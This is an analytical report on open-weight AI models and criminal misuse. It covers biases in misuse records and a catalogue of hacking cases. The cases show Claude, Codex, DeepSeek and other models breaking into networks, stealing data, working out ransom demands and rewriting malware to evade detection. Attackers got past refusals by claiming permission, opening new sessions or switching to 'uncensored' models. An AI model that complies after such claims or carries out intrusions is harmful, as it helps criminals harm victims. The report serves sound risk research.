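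CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists answer correctly and most other people get wrong. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos 93 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. These scores suggest that anyone could download graduate-level knowledge of science by June 2026. But a multiple-choice exam is poor evidence of whether a model can supply the specialist steps that are not in textbooks, which Amodei's forecast was about.

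The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the "dual-use" biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. CAISI did record some refusals, but on questions chosen for being sensitive, so the two findings don't conflict.

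The hacking results can't fill the gap, because the lag in biology may not be the same few months. AISI warns against using its tests to infer anything about other capabilities. A model can practise hacking millions of times on a computer and see at once whether it worked, but it has no such quick check on laboratory work.

Amodei's forecast remains unresolved. Exams and refusal rates can't show whether GLM-5.2 left gaps that would stop an untrained person, though trials with human participants come closer. Expert-level biology advice has therefore been available to download for somewhere between zero and five and a half months.

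### Exposure times

Persuasive text and realistic images have been available for longest, but their starting dates are matters of judgement. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) scores how far a model shifts opinions, but a score from 2026 can't show when open-weight models first became persuasive enough to matter. Llama 2 is a reasonable starting point for text because it wrote fluent prose on any political subject. For images, the obvious candidate is Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI published in August 2022. Its early pictures often had visible faults, so a stricter standard of realism would give a later date.

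*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites DeepSeek R1's results on a test of offensive hacking designed by the American research organisation MITRE as evidence that open-weight models had become useful to attackers. On that evidence, models that can help with routine hacking, meaning the use of known techniques, have been available to download since R1's release in January 2025. Models that could do most of the work themselves became available in the summer of 2026.

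These times all start at the first download, so they overstate how long most people have had practical access, because the largest models need more computing power than a home machine has. But the delay is short. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

| Capability | First available to download | Exposure time to December 2026 | Strength of the evidence for the date |
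|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic images | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | Over 4 years | Judgement; later on a stricter standard |
| Persuasive text | July 2023 (Llama 2) | Nearly 3½ years | Judgement |
| Routine hacking | January 2025 (DeepSeek R1) | Nearly 2 years | Moderate; models could run simple attacks themselves only from July 2026 |
| Advanced exploit development | Late August 2026 (GLM-5.3) | Just over 3 months | Strong for building exploits, weaker for whole operations |
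| Expert-level biology advice | June 2026 at the earliest (GLM-5.2) | 0 to 5½ months | Weak; tests cover exam knowledge and willingness to answer |

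## What can the records of misuse show, and what do they miss?

The date when people could first download a dangerous capability doesn't show whether anyone misused it. Evidence of misuse comes from six kinds of record: logs from attackers' own machines, complaints to police, hotline reports of illegal images, court cases, databases of AI incidents, and threat reports, in which AI developers or security firms describe malicious users they have detected. None of these was designed to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The most detailed records come from companies that can monitor only their own customers, so those records would mostly show misuse of closed models even if criminals preferred open-weight ones.

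### What a developer can see

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches a summary of each user's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About 69 per cent of the users had used Anthropic's Claude models to develop tools for attacks, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5 per cent had used them to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

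That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to identify the techniques. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their risk score also adds points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so someone who built malicious software and never released it can still score highly. A selected set of banned accounts can't establish their claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. It can't explain the 6.5 per cent either. Most attackers may work without AI once they are inside a network, or they may switch to a model that Anthropic can't see.

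Anthropic's later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says the cases in it "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. They are good evidence of what criminals can do with Claude, but counting them doesn't show how often criminals do it. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what a hacker could do with them. If those safeguards turned an attacker away, that person may have given up or downloaded an open-weight model, and Anthropic would have no way of knowing which.

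The developer of an open-weight model usually sees even less. People run such models on their own machines, on general-purpose cloud servers, or through services that specialise in hosting models (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). By default the developer observes none of this use, though a specialised host knows which model a customer is running and could help with monitoring. The output may not help investigators either, because private users can strip out any watermark or label that identifies text or images as AI-made (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

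Casper and colleagues count thousands of publicly available open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. This count tells us a little about supply and shows that some people want such models, but not how many of those people are criminals.

### What attackers left behind

Logs from attackers' machines could in principle avoid this problem, because they don't depend on a developer noticing anything. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published a study of prompt logs and other files that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The logs came from people using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and the researchers describe them as traces of cloud-based AI. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers used "mostly closed AI models". The study is therefore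 also skewed towards closed models, as well as towards careless hackers.

The records of misuse cover more than closed models. One Spanish-speaking hacker was using an AI model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram when the model refused to continue. The hacker switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work. Models described this way are usually open-weight ones with their safeguards removed, but Cisco Talos's account doesn't name the model or say where it ran. The case shows that criminals sometimes switch models after a refusal, but not how often.

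Even a log can leave AI's role unclear. In one case, researchers recovered a hacker's tools and standing instructions for an AI assistant, but no conversations. In another, a hacker took over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency and also used AI on the same servers, but nothing in the recovered conversations connected the AI to the mining tools. Anyone counting AI-enabled crimes would have to decide whether to include the second case.

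The logs and the banned accounts also give different impressions of who benefits from AI. Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28). Cisco Talos concluded that skill largely determines what a hacker gets out of AI. Novices could build tools that technically worked but had trouble improving them. These findings are compatible because Anthropic mainly saw what people asked for and how much the model contributed, while Cisco Talos could often see whether the finished product worked. Whether the product works is the better test of the vulnerable-world story, in which AI gives unskilled people dangerous power.

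### How equal misuse produces an unequal record

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 operations with closed models and 1,000 with open-weight models in one year. Developers of closed models detect and publish a fifth of the misuse on their services. Hosts of open-weight models detect a smaller share, and misuse of privately run models is discovered only when a hacker makes a mistake or the police seize a computer.

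| Model and access | True operations | Chance of entering the record | Recorded operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Open-weight, hosted | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Open-weight, private | 600 | 1% | 6 |

In this example, the record contains 200 operations with closed models and 26 with open-weight ones, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1, although the true ratio is 1 to 1. The whole difference arises because the chance of detection is 20 per cent for closed models and 2.6 per cent for open-weight ones. In general, the recorded ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the chances of detection.

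Nobody knows how likely misuse of closed models is to come to light compared with misuse of open-weight models. Suppose a set of threat reports contains nine cases involving closed models for every one involving an open-weight model. If both kinds of misuse are equally likely to come to light, criminals use closed models nine times as often. If misuse of closed models is 20 times as likely to come to light, criminals use open-weight models a little over twice as often.

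The same bias can distort trends. Suppose that half of the criminals using closed models switch to open-weight ones, and divide between hosted and private use in the same proportions as before. The number of recorded operations falls from 226 to 139, though nobody has stopped committing crimes. Criminals have had more reason to switch since the summer of 2026, when much stronger open-weight models came out. A fall in threat reports since then could mean that AI-assisted crime had declined, or only that criminals had moved to models where their operations are less likely to be recorded.

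### Complaints, hotlines and courts

Victims complain about a loss whichever model the criminal used, so their complaints don't over-represent misuse of closed models. But victims rarely know whether AI was involved. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI. A complaint from someone who invested in a fake AI company could get this label even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand. Conversely, the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI may be involved.

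The label was on about 22,000 of the million complaints the centre received in 2025. It was on 6 per cent of complaints about investment fraud, but on only 16 of the 3,611 about ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Fraudsters may use AI more than ransomware gangs do, or victims may be more likely to notice it in fraud. A victim can recognise a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, but can't tell whether somebody used AI to write the program that locked their files. The FBI didn't use the label before 2025, so the figures can't yet show a trend.

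Hotlines for child sexual abuse images have made errors in both directions. In the United States, technology companies report such images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) on a form with a single box for "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with this box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and the *New York Times* described a flood of AI-made abuse images. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-made images. It had been scanning its AI training data for matches with known photographs, with settings so broad that many of the matches were false. Before Bloomberg uncovered this in January 2026, the press release for a Senate bill had cited the *Times* article.

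NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* has since broken down the figures for the whole year. Of 1.5 million reports, just over 7,000 definitely concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images, while about 133,000 others didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI. Companies also failed to label many AI-generated images. From 2023 to 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, whereas NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

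Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, label an image as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says so, or if its creator left information about how they made it, according to *‘Infinite violations’: AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery, report finds* (Desmarais, 2026). As image generators improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, so analysts will probably mistake more AI-made images for photographs. The analysts also can't see behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* adds that its totals depend partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. Its analysts have noticed offenders taking up open-source video models, but the IWF doesn't record which images came from these models, so it can't count them.

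Court cases provide better evidence about individual crimes. Police who seize a computer may find a downloaded model and saved conversations, so prosecutions are one of the few ways to discover private use. A defence lawyer can also challenge the evidence, which nobody can do with a company's threat report. But police have to find a suspect first, and prosecutors may leave AI out of a case if they can prove the crime without it. Trials also take time, so very few people who misused GLM-5.3 after its weights came out in late August 2026 could have received a verdict by December.

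### What reaches an incident database

Incident databases collect cases from news stories and other public reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the process to a funnel with four filters. Someone has to detect the harm, someone has to recognise that AI played a part, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if half the cases that reach each filter pass it, only one in sixteen ends up in the database.

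The recorded cases are unusual. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, is neither complete nor representative, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial events and only a very small fraction of the incidents they report reach the database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent cases involving large English-speaking AI companies. This is another bias towards closed models, since a crime committed with ChatGPT is more newsworthy than the same crime committed with an altered model few readers have heard of.

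Totals can also change even if the amount of misuse doesn't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns that databases may record related events separately, so a count of incidents is not a count of distinct failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people report more incidents when AI gets more public attention, and that the number of accounts Anthropic bans depends partly on how much the company invests in detection.

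According to the framework with the four filters, governments sometimes suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, which can leave gaps in the records of violent attacks. A government could hardly hide an attack that killed 100 people, but it could keep quiet about a failed plot or about the help a plotter got from AI.

### Three levels of attribution

People often cite a case of AI misuse as evidence about open-weight models without saying how much it establishes. There are three possible claims, each harder to prove than the one before:

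1. The attacker used AI.
2. The attacker used an open-weight model.
3. The harm would not have happened without an open-weight model.

| Record | Did the attacker use AI? | Was the model open-weight? | Would the harm have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reports by closed-model developers | Yes | No, these cases involve the developer's own model | Not addressed |
| Logs from attackers' machines | Usually clear | Sometimes clear | Occasional clues |
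| Complaints to police | Only if the victim noticed | Almost never known | Unknown |
| Hotline reports | Often uncertain | Mostly analysts' impressions | Unknown |
| Court cases | Clear if police examined the devices | Sometimes clear | Rarely argued |
| Incident databases | As reliable as the news story | Rarely stated | Unknown |

The case of the hacker who switched to an uncensored model comes closest to the third claim, because that model did the work after another had refused. But most of the hackers in the Cisco Talos study got closed models to cooperate by simple means, such as claiming to have permission. This hacker might also have succeeded by persisting longer or trying a different closed model. Anthropic tries to estimate how much faster, larger or deeper AI made an attack, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI, and its estimates concern only Claude.

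### Working out marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose six steps for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models. One of their own examples is the automated search for flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat. Individual hackers, small groups or states could use AI to find flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk that exists anyway. Attackers had free tools for this before language models, and they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
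3. Describe the defences that exist anyway. Organisations protect their systems in layers, search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders who report them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in doing this with an open-weight model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a developer can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a defender doing the same thing.
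5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders will keep their better access to the best tools and will invest in using them, and more capable models won't drastically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of people who had not consented. Open-weight image models can be retrained to depict a particular person and run on an ordinary laptop, and several cases had already caused clear harm.

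The conclusion about software flaws needs revisiting because it described the models of early 2024, which were far weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3. The fourth step also has a problem. Developers can't monitor open-weight models, so a lack of known cases is roughly what we would expect whether or not criminals were using them. Fake sexual images circulate and victims find them, but a hacker who discovers a flaw with a model run privately has good reason to keep it secret. The paper's two conclusions may therefore differ partly because fake images are easier to detect.

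According to Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a summary of the paper, six of seven earlier studies of misuse, including the 2023 papers by Gopal and Seger and their colleagues, had not completed all the steps. The summary says those studies are insufficient to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though not necessarily wrong. By the same reasoning, the gaps don't show that the risk was small.

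### Who gains from a finding

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people believe that open-weight models are dangerous and that its own monitoring works. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it describes. It also lists "distillation", in which other developers copy its models' abilities, as one of seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and weapons development. Distillation may well help spread dangerous capabilities, but it also threatens Anthropic's business. But the company gains little from admitting that hackers used Claude to rob and spy on people, so those admissions are easier to believe.

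Cisco has the opposite interest when it comes to safeguards, because it sells security products. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that companies shouldn't trust the safeguards in AI models and should build their own protections. The logs support this advice, since simply claiming to have permission often got past the safeguards. But a security firm would be less likely to publicise a study showing that the safeguards were good enough.

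Supporters of open models have interests too. The marginal-risk paper has 25 authors, including people from Meta and from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, although the paper says their views may not be their employers'. A company that publishes weights also has little commercial reason to look for misuse of them, because it has no account to ban and any discovery would mainly help those who want to restrict its next release.

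## What have hackers been caught doing with AI?

Most of the hacking cases that investigators documented up to August 2026 involved closed models, partly because misuse of those models is easier to detect. Nearly all the attackers in the open-weight cases seem to have used someone else's servers. Both groups of cases show how much of an attack AI can carry out and what people still have to do.

### Chatbots for criminals

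In 2023, sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots without safeguards, such as WormGPT. Buyers can't easily check what these services run on. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a later chatbot, Xanthorox, which was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI built for attacks. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, and disabled the accounts behind it. Google believes criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones instead.

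Anthropic found a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers doing the opposite. They sold discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. A seller's description, or even a hacker's own belief, is therefore poor evidence of which model the hacker used.

### AI takes over the routine work

In mid-2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running programs with Claude, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health and emergency services. The criminal gave Claude a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then helped to break into networks, chose which data to take, and used the victims' finances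 to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, but Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

That September, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to begin an attack, when to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

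Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its findings. The 80 to 90 per cent is a share of the effort, which may differ from the share of the difficulty. Choosing a valuable target and deciding how to use its secrets take a person little time, but those decisions can determine whether an operation is worth anything.

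Anthropic called this campaign "a fundamental shift" in how advanced hackers use AI. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed hackers were using AI to research targets, write deceptive emails and develop code, but that it had not yet seen any of them gain "breakthrough capabilities". The two companies may have seen different things, since each mainly observes misuse of its own models.

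### One person, many victims

The best evidence about what AI does for an unskilled hacker comes from one man's records of more than 1,000 sessions with two AI coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He stole the Claude installation from a software developer in February 2026. He had copied both tools onto a server he had broken into, and the server's owner passed his files to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

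A low-skilled attacker breached at least 14 companies with instructions as vague as "recon this", meaning find out about this target. Claude looked for weak points, wrote the code to exploit them, and collected the data. He also carelessly asked it to edit his CV, which contained his full name. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that he got Claude to suggest ways to make money from the stolen data, but that nothing in the logs confirms he made any.

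Other lone attackers reached larger targets. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes one who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 in the attack, between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit, the security firm that investigated, says the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizen records.

Gambit also studied a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 while breaking into six organisations in June 2026 (Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*). The operator already had access to one victim's systems but didn't know which databases mattered, so Claude ranked them. At an Australian energy utility, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings and accidentally knocked the firewall offline, which could have alerted the victim.

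In a third operation, called Zerofot, the attacker had Claude Code and Codex build a program that searched the internet for passwords and keys left in public view. The program collected 2,975 working ones from 1,742 machines in seven weeks. The attacker used AI mostly before the attacks began, so banning their AI accounts afterwards would not have disabled the program.

### The September 2026 report

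The most capable attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report is a Russian espionage operation it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to Russian intelligence. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. It also stole the software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

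AI handled much of the work, from setting up deceptive websites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. People chose the targets and adjusted the automated routines. Anthropic argues that attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them, but it gives no figures for how long the rewritten malware stayed hidden.

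The report also covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. In one theft, the attackers used AI agents for nearly all of the work and copied login tokens, which let someone into an account without a password, from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

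Victim counts are a poor guide to how much AI helped. In another case, a break-in at one supplier led to data theft from thousands of its customers. That is far more victims than the lone hacker's 14 companies, but the attackers had to get into only one company.

Anthropic describes two smaller operations that are evidence about who can now mount an attack. In one, a group that included two Chinese undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search for unknown software flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated routines found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In the other, a French-speaking political activist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations.

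### When the model was open-weight

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, began investigating emails sent from hijacked accounts by people posing as ministry officials. The emails carried a malicious program called LameHug, which used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (The Hacker News (2025)). Once a victim opened it, LameHug prompted Qwen to generate commands for gathering documents and information about the computer, ran them, and sent the results to the attackers. According to MITRE, LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group (Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*).

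A programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably added little, though it may have varied them enough to make the program harder to recognise. Google found a similar program, HONESTCUE, that requested code from Gemini, so this technique doesn't depend on open weights.

The fullest account of an attacker relying on an open-weight developer's models comes from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its report (dated 30 July 2026 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*) describes a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who attacked more than 460 targets. He used DeepSeek through its developer's own service and had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. In a May session, DeepSeek looked up publicly known flaws, chose targets and tried to break in without further instructions.

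None of DeepSeek's independent attempts succeeded. The targets either required a login or didn't have the settings the attack needed. The hacker's manual attacks took data from three organisations and gained control of 11 servers. The AI tool accidentally exposed his entire working folder to the internet, which is how Unit 42 found him.

Unit 42 argues that the automated attacks failed only narrowly, since less carefully configured targets would have been vulnerable. That seems fair, but ordinary security outside the model stopped them, and that is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The successful manual attacks don't show what people can do without AI, because the hacker may have had help from Codex. He had given it access to the folders where he developed his attacks, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful campaigns, but couldn't establish what Codex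 did there. OpenAI said it had refused requests that broke its rules and had disabled an account it believed was his.

A larger campaign used both kinds of model. In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal broke into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in 55 countries (The Hacker News (2026)). Amazon, which investigated, said the criminal used weak passwords and login pages left open to the internet, and exploited no flaws in the devices. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reports that the recovered files showed use of both Claude and DeepSeek.

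Less is known about the remaining cases. Help Net Security describes RAGE, a set of attack tools that uses DeepSeek to advise its operator on managing hijacked computers that mine cryptocurrency. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig saw an attacker run an automated tool called VAPT with a model hosted on someone else's unprotected server (VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools*). The server used Ollama, software for running open-weight models. The hacker who switched to an "uncensored" model after a refusal also got results. Cisco Talos found that his AI agent had copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

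| Type of model | Case | Model and access | Known victims | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Extortionist, mid-2025 | Claude Code | Possibly 17 or more organisations | Set the goals and preferred methods |
| Closed | Chinese state group, September 2025 | Claude Code | A handful of about 30 targets | Chose targets and approved key steps |
| Closed | Intruder in Mexico, from December 2025 | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | Nine government organisations | One person ran the intrusion |
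| Closed | Lone hacker, from February 2026 | Opus 4.5, through a stolen installation, and GPT-5.2-Codex | At least 14 companies | Gave vague orders and reworded refused requests |
| Closed | Zerofot, April to May 2026 | Claude Code and Codex | 1,742 machines | Had AI build a search program |
| Closed | Ransomware operator, June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, through Claude Code | Six organisations | Decided what to steal, with Claude's advice |
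| Closed | GTG-20006, reported September 2026 | Claude | Email from at least eight organisations, among other thefts | Chose targets and adjusted the routines |
| Closed | ShinyHunters affiliates, reported September 2026 | Claude, partly through stolen keys | Thousands of organisations, mostly through suppliers | Set general goals and made the demands |
| Closed | Group with Chinese students, reported September 2026 | Claude | At least three of about 50 targets | Developed tools and took part in break-ins |
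| Closed, perhaps mixed | Political activist, spring 2026 | Claude, through stolen keys, and unnamed models | At least 14 of 42 targets | Chose targets and directed AI agents |
| Open-weight | LameHug, July 2025 | Qwen, hosted by Hugging Face | Ukrainian officials, number unknown | Everything except writing some commands |
| Open-weight | RAGE, reported August 2026 | DeepSeek, access unknown | Unknown | Ran the operation with AI advice |
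| Probably open-weight | VAPT, June 2026 | Unnamed model on someone else's server | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mixed | Firewall campaign, early 2026 | Claude and DeepSeek | Over 600 devices | Built a tool that fed stolen data to the models |
| Mixed | Hacker in Zhuhai, reported July 2026 | DeepSeek's own service, some use of Codex | Three organisations and 11 servers | Carried out the successful attacks |
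| Unclear | Telegram hacker, reported August 2026 | Unnamed "uncensored" model | Over 1,300 users of one app | Guided the first tests, then let the agent run |

### Why use a model that someone else can monitor?

None of these attackers is known to have run a model on their own hardware. Some hackers probably do so unnoticed, but investigators would probably have found at least two of these attacks even if the attackers had run their models privately. They discovered LameHug from emails and the Zhuhai hacker from his exposed folder, not from the records of a company hosting the model.

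Convenience is a likely reason hackers used hosted models instead of running their own. LameHug had to be small enough to email, and Qwen's 32 billion parameters would not fit in an attachment. Avoiding Hugging Face would have meant setting up and maintaining a server for the model. Claude Code and Codex can also already write programs, run them and correct their mistakes, whereas someone with only a model's weights has to add software that does this.

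Closed models were also better for much of this period. The lone hacker was using Opus 4.5 by February 2026, and GLM-5.2, which got about as far on AISI's simulated company network, didn't come out until June. But performance can't be the whole explanation. He used what he could steal, and it was good enough even though, according to OALABS Research, his models were at least a generation old.

Stolen access removes much of the advantage of a private model. An attacker with someone else's key (a code that lets a program use a paid service) pays nothing, and the provider records the activity under the owner's account. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that one group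 collects login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

Attackers can also steal access to open-weight models. Zenity Labs found hacking tools running on other people's exposed AI servers, as Sysdig had. This makes hosted and private use harder to separate, because the attacker is using someone else's private machine, and the owner may not know there is anything to monitor.

Finally, refusals gave attackers little reason to stop using these models. In the lone hacker's 1,000-odd sessions, Claude flagged nine violations of its rules and Codex flagged one. He usually got round refusals by claiming to have permission, as hackers in the Cisco Talos study did. Claude also refused the ransomware operator once, after recognising that it was inside a live system, but it complied when the operator started a new session and claimed to have permission. Stricter refusals would also obstruct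 real security testers.

Refusals sometimes change which models attackers use. Unit 42 thinks the Zhuhai hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because the American services limited what he could do. If closed models become stricter while open-weight models improve, more attackers will have a reason to do the same.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the lone hacker "could easily achieve" the same automation with Qwen 3.6 running on his own machine. This is plausible for routine attacks, and OALABS Research also thinks Kimi could probably do the job, but neither tested it. If they are right, an open model would have added risk in his case mainly by removing a provider's chance to notice him and cut him off, since closed models had already helped him.

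### Has the skill gap collapsed?

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state hackers and individuals, and that the main difference between them is now what they want. CyberScoop repeats the claim in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The claim combines two ideas, that one person can now do the work of many and that an unskilled person can now do the work of an expert.

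The cases support the first idea well. One activist attacked 42 organisations, and one ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even without a comparison group, it is hard to see how one person could have done so much by hand.

Evidence for the second idea is weaker because many of the victims were easy to attack. Amazon rated the skill of the criminal behind the firewall campaign as low to medium, but weak passwords were enough to get in. When novices met more resistance, AI often failed to make up for their lack of skill. Cisco Talos describes a Portuguese-speaking security tester who had AI try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. More skilled operators used a toolkit called Hephaestus to run break-ins unattended over several months, mostly in Southeast Asia.

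Skill also matters after a break-in. GTG-20006 kept rebuilding its tools to stay hidden, while the lone hacker gave away his name and is not known to have earned anything. To show that the gap between beginners and skilled hackers had closed, Anthropic would need cases in which beginners got into well-defended government networks and stayed there unnoticed. Anthropic reports that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, which is some evidence that the gap remains.

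Anthropic also concedes that the attacks were "familiar", relying on stolen passwords, devices that nobody had updated, and deceptive emails. That is still compatible with the vulnerable-world story, in which more people become able to cause serious harm, because they could do so with old methods. But familiar methods also lend some support to the defensive-diffusion story, because defenders already know how to stop them. A second check at login would have blocked many of the logins that used stolen or guessed passwords. It is hard to get everyone to use one, especially as Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to reach organisations that were previously not worth the trouble.

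Under both stories, we would expect criminals to use AI to do more of what they already did, so these cases hardly favour either. Unknown flaws matter more, because nobody can patch a flaw that no defender has found. The activist used one to get into at least four websites, and the group with the students confirmed several in its own tests. But one of the students had already interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so the group is poor evidence that AI gives beginners this ability.

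## Did attacks change once stronger open-weight models came out in mid-2026?

In May 2026, an AI agent (a program that lets a model plan and carry out many steps by itself) running on a DeepSeek model failed every time it tried to break into a target unaided. By mid-October, agents that apparently ran on a newer DeepSeek model had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies. The three releases that most improved the hacking ability of open-weight models came out between those dates: GLM-5.2 on 16 June, Kimi K3 in late July and GLM-5.3 in late August.

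If those releases changed what attackers do, attacks with open-weight models should have grown afterwards, and grown faster than attacks with closed ones. Attacks with open-weight models probably did grow. It is much harder to show that they grew faster, because closed models also improved over the summer.

### A hundred companies for about $5,000

On 25 September a Chinese-speaking hacker began using a group of AI agents to attack shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks the agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) names the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins among the victims. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge discovered the campaign while looking for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source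 program that divides a problem among several agents. Fagerland could watch the campaign because the hacker had left the control panels open to the internet.

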